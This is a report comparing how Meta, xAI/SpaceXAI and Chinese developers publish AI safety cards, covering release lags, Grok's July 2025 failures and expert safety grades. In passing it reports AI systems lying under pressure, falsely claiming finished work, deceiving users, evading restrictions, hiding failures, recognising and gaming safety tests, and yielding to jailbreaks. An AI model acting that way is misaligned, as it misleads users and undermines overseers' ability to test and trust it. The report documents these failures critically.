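| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | August 2026 | Not exact | Card listed by Free Systems |
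| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | September 2026 | Not exact | Card listed by Free Systems |

In April 2026, Meta replaced Llama with a new family, Muse, and published a long safety report on Muse Spark, the family's first model. The change in length is hard to attribute to any one cause. By then California required the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, which might not have fit in a six-page card. Meta also ran Muse Spark on its own servers, while anyone could download Llama 4.

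Free Systems, a project that turns model cards into trading cards, includes three later Meta models in its index of 28: Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Spark 1.3. The index is good evidence that Meta published some document on each, but it gives little information about timing because it lists only a month, which could be the model's or the document's. The index is also selective, omitting the original Muse Spark and a version 1.1 that Meta's numbering suggests exists. A compiler would need to look for both on Meta's site.

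Of these models, Muse Glimmer most needed a card at release, because Meta published its weights and cannot add a filter to copies already downloaded. Readers of the card also need to know whether Meta tested the model with filters and instructions that the downloaded copies lack.

### Grok 4 and the failures of July 2025

xAI's chatbot is called Grok. It is available in its own app and on X, the social network that Elon Musk also owns, where it replies to users in public. The table shows xAI's main releases.

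| xAI model | Release | Card | Lag in days | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | None | No card | None |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 | Model card, seven pages before references |
| Grok 4 Heavy | 9 July 2025 | None of its own | No card | None |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | 0 | Model card |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 0 | Model card |
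| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19 November 2025 | Not found | Unknown | See below |
| Grok 4.20 | 10 March 2026, to developers | 7 April 2026 | 28 | Model card |
| Grok 4.3 | By 15 May 2026 | Day not recorded | Not exact | Model card, according to Microsoft |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 | Model card, longer version on 20 July |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 to 17 August 2026 | 5 at most | Model card, about 40 pages |
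| Grok 4.7 | Not recorded | Not found | Unknown | See below |

On Tuesday 8 July 2025, the day before xAI released Grok 4, an earlier version of Grok began posting antisemitic remarks on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". Musk said on Wednesday that the chatbot had been "too eager to please" and that xAI would fix the problem. He and his team presented Grok 4 that evening in an hour-long demonstration but did not mention the episode, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

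xAI published no card with Grok 4. Willison (2025) noticed this at launch and argued that xAI would have to do much better if it wanted developers to build on its models. He later recorded that xAI had published a post-mortem on 12 July, which blamed the "MechaHitler" posts on a set of instructions in the chatbot's prompt. One of his readers, Ian Bicking, had already doubted that kind of explanation. Other companies' models do not turn to Nazism after a small change of instructions, he argued, so the fact that Grok did suggests that xAI took less care in training it.

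Two more failures appeared in Grok 4 within days. When users asked its opinion on subjects such as Israel and Gaza, it sometimes searched for Musk's views and matched its answer to them. When they asked its surname, it searched the web, found a viral joke about "MechaHitler" and repeated it. xAI confirmed both failures, explained their causes, and changed its prompts, which it published. Nolan (2025) reported this on 17 July in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. By then, xAI had not told her whether a system card existed or would be published.

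The dates line up as follows:

- 8 July: an earlier version of Grok posts antisemitic remarks on X.
- 9 July: xAI releases Grok 4 without a card.
- 12 July: xAI publishes its post-mortem on the posts.
- By 17 July: outsiders have circulated examples of Grok 4 searching for Musk's views, and xAI has explained them.
- 20 August: date of the Grok 4 card.

Outsiders were the first to disclose Grok's antisemitic posts, since users of X watched Grok write them. Outsiders were probably also the first to disclose its searches for Musk's views, since Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was pointing to examples while he criticised the missing system card. It is less clear who disclosed the surname failure first, because xAI said it had spotted the problem itself, and only the dates of users' posts could show who made it public first.

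Marks called xAI's silence "reckless" and said it broke with practice at the other large developers. His main question was which tests xAI had run and whether the results called for stronger safeguards, which was fair to ask even though he works for a competitor. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

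### What xAI published in August

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days after the release. The wording on the cover is "Last updated", so an earlier version is possible, but the file's web address has the same date, and xAI linked to that file from a later card. Nolan's report of 17 July rules out the first eight days.

In the card, xAI divided its tests into three groups: whether people can abuse the model, whether the model has harmful tendencies of its own, and whether it knows things that would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. The results are uneven:

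- Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests it should have refused, even when testers tried to get around its safeguards. The highest rate was 1%.
- In tests where it could use tools and carry out a malicious task step by step, it complied in 14% of cases.
- On MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that put pressure on a model to lie, it contradicted its own stated beliefs 43% of the time.
- On a test of practical virology, the version in xAI's apps scored 71% and the version for developers 60%. Human experts average 22%.

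xAI wrote that expert-level biology was its area of highest concern, and it added filters for biological and chemical weapons to all its products. It ran no tests for radiological or nuclear weapons. It reasoned that governments restrict the relevant information and closely monitor the materials. Its overall conclusion was that Grok 4 posed a low risk of malicious use or loss of control.

The refusal results do not describe the model that people used in July. By August, xAI had added its refusal policy to Grok's standing instructions, along with warnings about attempts to evade it. xAI wrote that this greatly reduced harmful answers, but it published only the figures with these measures in place, so readers cannot tell how often Grok 4 would have helped with a crime on 9 July, or how it behaves for a company that replaces xAI's instructions with its own. xAI also disclosed that earlier versions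 of Grok had been willing to help with serious crimes and easy to hijack with hidden instructions. Because those versions had no cards, many of their users may have first learned this after xAI had replaced the models.

The card also does not mention two of that summer's failures, the "MechaHitler" posts and the searches for Musk's views. xAI did test for political bias by asking paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and comparing the tone of the two answers. Grok 4 averaged 0.36 on a scale from 0 for no bias to 1 for significant bias. xAI said bias mattered because Grok on X could shape public debate, yet it reported the result only for the version it sells to developers. The test would not show whether the model had looked up Musk's opinion before answering.

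Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4 through its cloud service, reached a less favourable view. In its catalogue entry, *Grok 4*, it warned customers that its own tests had found the model less aligned than the other models it offered directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety tests. The two companies may have run different tests on different set-ups, so the results do not necessarily conflict. But xAI's figures depend heavily on its own instructions, and Microsoft's warning suggests that customers should not count on getting the same results.

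xAI released Grok 4 Heavy on the same day. It runs several lines of reasoning in parallel and has no card of its own. The case resembles that of OpenAI's Pro models, but *Grok (xAI)*, a reference page on systems-analysis.ru, describes Heavy as a subscription feature that developers could not buy as a separate model. Someone compiling a table could reasonably treat Heavy as a setting and delete its row.

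### The lawsuit over safety testing

Devin Kim, an early xAI engineer, sued the company in a California state court shortly before SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, listed its shares in June 2026. He alleges that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. Neither company had commented publicly when Financial Express summarised the complaint.

Kim joined xAI in 2024 and later led work on the tools for post-training, the stage that shapes how a finished model behaves. He alleges that he repeatedly warned executives that releasing Grok without proper safeguards "virtually guaranteed" unlawful behaviour, including discrimination and help with weapons of mass destruction. He mostly blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who left the company in February 2026. According to the complaint, Ba disregarded Musk's instructions to set up safety processes and said he would rather release an unsafe model than one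 that performed poorly, and Musk "ultimately had to intervene".

Kim's allegation most relevant to public documents is that Ba misrepresented metrics during the launch of a programming model the complaint calls Grok Code 1, to avoid an audit that EU law required. The model is apparently Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI released on 28 August 2025, eight days after the date on the Grok 4 card. Financial Express does not report any claim that xAI's published cards contained false figures. But if a court found that the company had misreported results to avoid an audit, readers would have reason to doubt other figures from the same period.

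Kim says he was about to present his safety findings and proposals to the team when Ba dismissed him in mid-September 2025. xAI published the card for Grok 4 Fast on 19 September.

### From Grok 4 Fast to Grok 4.7

xAI published its next two cards on time. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the model, 19 September, and so does xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from 17 November. xAI announced Grok 4.1 Fast two days after Grok 4.1. No card of its own turned up for that model. xAI posts each card as a separate file, though, so one could exist without being easy to find.

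The cards also show how xAI changed its approach to refusals. For Grok 4, it relied mainly on instructions that told the model what to decline. For Grok 4.1, it described training the model on examples of good answers to both harmless and harmful requests. According to the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI trained that model on reasoning about the refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, to help it better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A model trained to refuse depends less on its instructions, so its test results should carry over better to customers who write their own. xAI used the same refusal test for the Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 cards, so readers can compare their results.

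The Grok 4.20 card came out on 7 April 2026. AI CERTs' *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push* says the model opened to developers on 10 March, 28 days earlier. AI CERTs sells training courses and is not a strong source for a date, so xAI's own announcement would be better evidence. AI CERTs also reports that xAI was updating the model every week. If so, the version on sale when the card appeared could have been four updates newer than the one developers first used.

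The main evidence of a card for the next version, Grok 4.3, is in Microsoft's catalogue, where *Grok 4.3* refers customers to an xAI card for details of the model's risks and safeguards. According to systems-analysis.ru, xAI retired the original Grok 4 on 15 May 2026 and redirected requests for it to Grok 4.3. A company whose software still requested Grok 4 would from then on have received answers from a model that the Grok 4 card did not describe.

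SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch on 8 July. According to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, users of the programming tool Cursor got access on 8 July and the public launch followed on 9 July. Park also notes that there was no card. The first version of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after Cursor users got access.

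This lag is short, but unlike the 42-day lag for Grok 4, it came after California's deadline took effect. If Grok 4.5 passed the law's computing threshold, which is likely for the company's most capable model, its report was due by the day of release. The same would apply to Grok 4.20. The law accepts a report in any form on the developer's website, so a late card does not prove a breach unless SpaceXAI also failed to publish the information elsewhere. xAI's *Trust & Safety* says the company publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models but gives no deadline.

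SpaceXAI replaced the Grok 4.5 card after six days, and a compiler should keep both versions because they rank Grok 4.5 differently. The first card compared models on CyberGym, which tests whether they can reproduce known software flaws and build working attacks. It gave Grok 4.5 a score of 80.4%, GPT-5.5 73.7% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 0%, because Opus 4.8 had refused every task. The revised *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) used scores that other developers had measured without safeguards. Opus 4.8 rose to 78.1%, and Grok 4.5 fell from first place to third, behind Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

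The second change seems to have introduced a mistake. The first card gave Grok 4.5 a score of 85.3% on DeepSearchQA, a test of answering questions through web searches. The revised card gives 38.4%, with 40.7% for Opus 4.8. Both figures match the models' scores on an unrelated database test a page earlier. SpaceXAI's next card gives 85.3% again, so the low figure was almost certainly a copying error. The error made Grok look worse, so there is no reason to think it was deliberate rather than hasty.

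Sources conflict on when the next card appeared. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has the same date on its cover. But within a day of the launch, Forkast complained in *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) that the model had come out without a card. Forkast may have missed the file, or SpaceXAI may have posted it days later under the launch date. The change log establishes only that a first version existed before the revision of 17 August, so the lag is between zero and five days.

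SpaceXAI stated in both the Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards that their main purpose is to describe what the model can do. The Grok 4.6 card devotes about 20 pages to programming, office work, engineering, research and web search, and 11 to safety. The older Grok 4 card was much shorter but almost entirely about safety, so the growth in length overstates how much more SpaceXAI now publishes on risk.

The safety results for Grok 4.6 are mixed. Compared with Grok 4.5, it complied less often with standard attempts to get around its safeguards (0.04%, down from 0.73%) and refused all the test requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. Five other measures of its behaviour got worse:

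| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests on StrongREJECT, a public set of attacks | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Lying under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Unsupported or invented facts | 0.98% | 1.7% |
| Failures in conversations about self-harm | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Giving up a correct answer to agree with a user's wrong one | 0.01% | 0.04% |

All five rates are low, and SpaceXAI published them openly. But in its commentary on refusals, SpaceXAI writes that Grok 4.6 generally refuses more reliably than its predecessor, and it does not point out the rises anywhere in the text. Researchers at Simula made a similar complaint about Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The lying rate is not comparable with Grok 4's 43%, because SpaceXAI now uses an adapted test that no longer counts answers in which the model is obviously playing a role.

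The new card omits several tests that were in the Grok 4.5 card. Most of them measured ordinary ability, but two covered the model's honesty and bias. The first measured how often the model falsely reported finishing work. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84% of the time, against 59% for Opus 4.8, and anyone who gives Grok long programming jobs would want to know whether the new model does as well. The second measured what SpaceXAI called epistemic bias, which was an odd test to drop because Grok has already had one public scandal over its opinions.

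SpaceXAI wrote that outsiders tested Grok 4.6's hacking skills without safeguards and corroborated its findings, but it did not name the testers. It also stated that the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry was below the thresholds in its risk framework. The card does not give those thresholds, so readers have to look them up to see how close the model came.

A search found neither a card nor a dated launch announcement for Grok 4.7. A card may still exist, since the Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards have URLs that end in random characters and can't be guessed from the model's name.

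## Chinese developers

Most Chinese developers publish no safety results with their models. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that it had checked 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine models (1.1%) had one at or before launch. The companies may have done much more testing than they published. Chinese regulators also receive test results that the public never sees.

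### The SemiAnalysis census

The nine companies are Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai, the international brand of Zhipu. The census runs from 2021 to 15 September 2026. According to Arab48, it contains 741 models meant for products and 116 research models. SemiAnalysis recorded when each model became public, its licence and whether people could download its weights. It then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results.

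SemiAnalysis counted a release only if it found a figure or a substantive conclusion about that particular model. The result could concern harmful answers, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. General claims about safety work did not count.

SemiAnalysis left out, for example, DeepSeek's public document on how it trains its models. In it, DeepSeek says that it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests and is building internal systems to manage risk. It also admits that its models can produce false information and that it cannot fully prevent this. The document does not show how often any DeepSeek model gives a dangerous answer.

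| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for the named model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A claim of safety work, but no figures | 10 | 1.2% |
| A mention only in press or investor accounts | 3 | 0.4% |
| Nothing | 813 | 94.9% |

Published results usually came late. SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), a Russian account of the census, reports that 16 releases got results after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Critics treated it as a scandal when xAI took the same 42 days to publish its card for Grok 4. Nine releases had results on time, and press accounts do not explain the timing of the other six, which SemiAnalysis may not have been able to date.

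Only four of the nine documents available at launch covered how the model behaves, and SemiAnalysis found tests of cyberattack or biological capabilities in only three documents.

Of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, 93% had no published results, compared with 96.4% of all releases. SecurityLab calls reasoning models the most noticeable gap, though they were slightly better covered than the rest. The 93% figure is worrying mainly because these models are among the most capable.

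### What the percentages can support

Alibaba accounts for 238 of the 857 releases because the census counts every size and dated version of Qwen, its main model family. SemiAnalysis did not apply a result for one size to the others. In June 2024, for example, Alibaba released Qwen2 in five sizes and published a safety comparison for the largest, so only one of the five releases counts as having a result. A company that released only one size and tested it the same way would score 100%. SemiAnalysis therefore warned against reading the company rates as a ranking.

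The long period covered also lowers the overall rate. OpenAI published its GPT-4 system card in 2023, so a Chinese company that released a model in 2021 had no such example to follow. A rate for 2025 and 2026 alone would better reflect current practice.

The Indian Express notes that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. Under the census's rule, OpenAI would get no credit for a small model that relies on a larger model's card, and each of its many dated versions would need its own result. Its rate would therefore be far lower than its record on flagship models suggests.

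SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities in all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding is easier to compare across countries because it does not depend on how many model sizes a company sells. Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers all three areas, so there is a gap at the top of the market, though nobody has measured it in percentage points.

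### What a technical report contains instead

Most Chinese developers publish a technical report that describes the model's architecture, its training data in general terms, the training method, the computing cost, and its scores on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Engineers can learn more from some of these reports than from an American system card, since OpenAI and Anthropic disclose little about how they train their models. But the reports may contain nothing about the model's risks.

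| Model | Release | Published safety results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 (Alibaba) | June 2024 | At launch, for the largest size |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | None in the technical report |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | September 2025, about eight months later |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | None in the technical report |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | None in the technical report |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | In a technical report later that month |
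| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | None in the technical report |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August 2026 | Cyber capability scores at launch |

DeepSeek's report on V3, the model that first drew wide attention to the company abroad, is typical in describing training in detail but including no safety results. It gives the number of chips and the 2.8 million chip-hours used in the final training run, and explains at length how DeepSeek kept the chip-hours low.

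When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, the accompanying paper mentioned safety only in passing, noting that R1 did worse than V3 on a test of factual questions in Chinese, mainly because safety training had made it refuse some of them. DeepSeek added a safety evaluation eight months later, when the journal Nature published a revised version of the paper. DeepSeek rated R1 on its own as moderately safe, about level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and much safer when combined with the risk control system that DeepSeek runs on its own service. That system does not come with the weights, so the moderate rating is the relevant one for people who downloaded the model.

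Other evidence suggests that the better rating was too generous. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, from the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, cites a finding from DeepSeek's technical papers that its model gave in to jailbreaks up to three times as often as equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. Lingua Sinica does not name the paper, but the figure probably comes from the R1 evaluation, because DeepSeek responded to the problem with the same risk control system. When the group tried simple jailbreaks on DeepSeek's own website, where the system was presumably running, it obtained instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives. Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max gave similar answers. The group did not report a success rate, so this shows only that the safeguards can fail easily.

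DeepSeek did not keep up the practice of publishing safety tests. *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article by Shakeel Hashim in the newsletter *Transformer*, found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the document that came with V3.2. Hashim thought V3.2 itself was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but he worried that a later model would be and that nobody could take back its weights. He also accepted that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing the results.

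DeepSeek V4 was available by June 2026. The best public evidence about its published tests is SemiAnalysis's finding on frontier text models, which implies that DeepSeek published no set of tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, though it may have published narrower results.

Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax also vary from one model to the next. Alibaba compared Qwen2 with GPT-4 and a French model, Mixtral, on requests involving crime, fraud, pornography and privacy, but its report on the next major generation, Qwen3, has nothing similar. Moonshot tested Kimi K2 with an open-source tool that tries attacks such as hiding instructions and repeatedly rephrasing a refused request, and it published the pass rates beside those of DeepSeek and Qwen models. These tests cover only behaviour, not the ability to help with weapons or hacking, but they show that a developer can publish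 something useful without a large safety team. MiniMax's report on M1 concentrates on the model's ability to handle very long documents and on how cheaply MiniMax trained it.

### GLM-5.3

According to SecurityLab, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to an American-style assessment of dangerous capabilities. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026. TMTPost's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* reported that Z.ai opened the API five days later. Z.ai held back the weights for longer.

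Z.ai published GLM-5.3's cybersecurity scores on the day of the announcement. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which requires a model to understand a real flaw and build a working attack on it, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's 24.4%.

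Margins of less than a point on CyberGym mean little if the companies ran the test differently. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face describes its set-up, so readers can compare it with a rival's. The model ran inside Anthropic's Claude Code at its highest reasoning effort, with no web tools and no time limit on each task.

Z.ai also worked with more than ten security teams, including groups from Tsinghua University, Qi An Xin and Tencent, to test real software. They found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, and began submitting them to China's national vulnerability databases. Yicai's report calls this red-teaming, but system cards usually use that term for attacks on the model itself, and these teams were attacking other people's code. The exercise is good evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do, but it did not test whether the model refuses to find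 vulnerabilities for criminals.

Anyone can run an open-weight model without its developer's filters. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that Z.ai would release the model's weights two weeks after launch, following additional safety evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, added that vetted security partners took part. It contrasted this temporary restriction with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest models for security work.

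The delay did not solve the problem of misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor that has argued for restricting such models, but others can repeat the tests because the weights are public. If Z.ai had published a refusal rate at launch, users would have had this warning six weeks earlier.

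Before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, people were already using it under the name Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Z.ai later confirmed that the two were the same. The publication lag therefore starts on the day Ox Alpha appeared, although users could not have looked up a system card then because they did not know whose model it was.

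Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to release its weights about a week later, on 27 July, according to ChinaTalk's podcast transcript *Kimi and Xi*. A gap like this is the developer's last chance to publish a safety report before people have copies of the model that the developer cannot recall.

### China's rules and the unpublished tests

China's binding AI safety rules mainly concern applications and their effects on users. They do not require developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities or to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do.

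In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that companies held up models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals, which amounted to licences. He said that approval has since become more like registration, though companies still have to run a battery of tests and submit the results. According to Sheehan, they spend the overwhelming majority of their testing time on content, such as political and social topics.

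Under a 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it ought not to answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. SemiAnalysis would have counted published refusal rates in its census, but the census omits any that a company measures and files without publishing.

The filings therefore explain part of the 94.9%, mostly for ordinary chatbots. They do not explain the lack of public tests for biological or cyber risks, because regulators do not require those tests. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so putting a model's weights on an American website does not by itself trigger the same checks.

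The standards committee published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. It names many of the risks that Anthropic and OpenAI test for, including models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their capabilities, escape from isolated environments or improve themselves. SemiAnalysis found that the framework imposes no mandatory duties tied to a model's capability. Compliance Week argues that China could easily add them because regulators already collect information on training data, algorithms and safety controls. Regulators would need new standards on what triggers a review and what evidence to file, but no new legal theory. The public would see the results only if the rules also required publication.

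*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by the think tank Asia Society, found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and not as a research priority of its own. A lab with that attitude has some reason to stop once its filing satisfies the regulator. Several people Asia Society spoke to blamed American chip restrictions, which they said leave Chinese labs with fewer resources for testing. This may explain why a company skips expensive tests of dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't explain well why a company would not publish the results of tests it has already run.

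Nobody outside the companies knows how many tests for dangerous capabilities they run. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats an anonymous claim that DeepSeek runs such tests before each release without disclosing them. The post estimates the chance that DeepSeek's tests are state-of-the-art at less than one in five. Both the claim and the estimate are weak evidence, and DeepSeek could settle the matter by publishing its test results.

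Chinese institutions outside the companies fill only some of the gap. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated think tank, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists tests of programming models and AI agents in the 2026 round. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the body representing China among the world's AI safety institutes did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. Chinese companies have some binding duties that American companies lack. According to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised China's requirements for labelling AI content and reporting incidents, even though they gave the Chinese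 companies low grades.

### Open weights as a substitute for a card

Another defence of the missing cards is that the models have open weights. Anyone can download a model such as GLM-5.3 and test it, which nobody can do with Claude or GPT-6. Outsiders who distrust Z.ai's figures can rerun the tests and examine the model without the developer's filters. On this view, a developer that publishes its weights is more open than one that publishes a 300-page system card but withholds the weights.

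Open weights let outsiders test a model, and some have done so. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September, about a month after launch. Reuters reported in October that Chinese AI agents had deceived users, evaded restrictions and concealed failures in tests. But outside tests come after release, when people are already using the model, and researchers choose the models that interest them, so they are unlikely to test 238 Alibaba releases. Outsiders also cannot learn from open weights how a model behaved during months of use inside the company, and some Chinese models, including Qwen-3-Max, have no public weights at all.

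Outside testing is also becoming less reliable. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Researchers who have the weights can read the model's reasoning to see when it recognises a test, which they often cannot do with a closed model. But this takes time, and the developer could have done it before releasing the model.

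## Measuring how much a card tells

A developer can publish a card for every model on launch day and still tell readers very little about how those models behave. Coverage and publication lag don't measure this, so a comparison also needs a measure of depth, meaning how much usable information each card gives. Existing methods include counting pages, asking experts for grades and giving points for each item a company discloses. They often give different results for the same developer, and none was designed to count failures. Asking five questions about each card works better for that purpose than giving it a score.

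### Length

The page counts in circulation in mid-2026 ran from 319 for Claude Fable 5 and about 160 for a Meta report down to 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. Only the 319 comes from a named reader's count, so the others are provisional. It is also unclear what some of them cover:

- The 319 pages also cover Mythos 5.
- The Meta figure presumably describes the company's *Safety & Preparedness Report* on Muse Spark.
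- The 77 could belong to OpenAI's preview card for GPT-5.6 or to the full card.
- Google spread its account of Gemini 3 Pro over a short model card, a longer report under its Frontier Safety Framework and a supplement on methods, as Samadi (2026) explains in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*. The 26 pages may be the longer report or several documents together.

Page counts can differ even for a single card. Samadi lists the Claude 4 card at 124 pages, while Willison counted 120 on the day it came out. Free Systems counts words instead, which at least removes differences in page size and works for cards that OpenAI publishes as web pages.

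Even with a better unit, length does not measure quality. For the July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, Future of Life Institute staff noted the pages on which each developer covered biological and chemical weapons. Meta used 19 pages for Muse Spark, Anthropic 11 for Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI 8 for GPT-5.5. Google used part of one page in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card and referred readers to the report on the older Gemini 3 Pro, which has four pages on the subject. The institute's experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a C+ for risk assessment and Meta a D+. Those grades cover much more than weapons, so they don't measure the quality of the weapons sections alone, but they do show that the developer with the longest section need not get the best grade.

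Samadi's explanation is that a long report can make readers confident before they understand its limits. He thinks a good card lets an outsider follow the reasoning from a test result to the decision to release, by showing which model the developer tested, what threshold it used, what safeguards it added and what risk remained. He credits Meta with doing this for Muse Spark. Meta reported that the model probably reached Meta's high-risk category for chemistry and biology before safeguards, and that the remaining risk was acceptable afterwards. In contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4o card gave an overall label of "medium" based on a single category, persuasion, and people may remember the label but forget the test behind it.

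A long card can also bury its most important results. Researchers at Simula complained that the 319-page card did this with three regressions. Samadi's close reading of eight documents from four companies is a better guide to such problems than a page count, but it is one person's judgement. He did not code the cards line by line, and a search found no study that has done so for recent system cards.

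### Grades from a panel of experts

The *AI Safety Index* grades companies in six areas, and the one closest to depth is risk assessment. It has six indicators. Three concern the developer's own work:

- whether it tested for dangerous capabilities,
- how clearly it explained its elicitation, meaning its efforts to draw out everything the model can do, and
- whether it ran uplift trials, which compare people attempting a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

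The other three concern outsiders:

- whether independent experts reviewed the developer's safety evaluations,
- whether outsiders tested the model before release, and
- whether the company rewards people who report ways around its safeguards.

The institute's staff collect evidence from cards, other public documents and a survey of the companies, then give it to a panel of academics and policy specialists for grading. The panel had eight members in December 2025 and seven in July 2026. Grades are absolute, so every company could in principle get an A. An A requires comprehensive tests and independent review, and an F means no credible assessment. Panel members choose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades for each area, then averages the six areas to get an overall score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

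The table combines the results from the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition with those from July 2026.

| Developer | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, December 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C+ |
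| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D | D- |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D+ | F |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | D | F |
| Alibaba | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | D | F |

Meta gained 0.22 points and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI lost 0.52 points and fell from fourth to seventh. The ranks exaggerate Meta's progress, because only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth in December. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C by losing only 0.03 points. The July text lists the grade as C+, but a C fits the institute's scale, on which a C+ starts at 2.3.

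Little of xAI's fall came from its cards. Its grade for risk assessment fell only from D to D-, while governance fell from D to F and information sharing from C to D. xAI also stopped answering the institute's survey, while Meta, which had not answered in December, did so for July. Taking part in the survey is one of the graded indicators, and the answers give the panel evidence that may not be in any card. The institute assessed xAI on Grok 4.1, from November 2025, although xAI had published a card for Grok 4.20 eight weeks before the evidence cut-off of 3 June.

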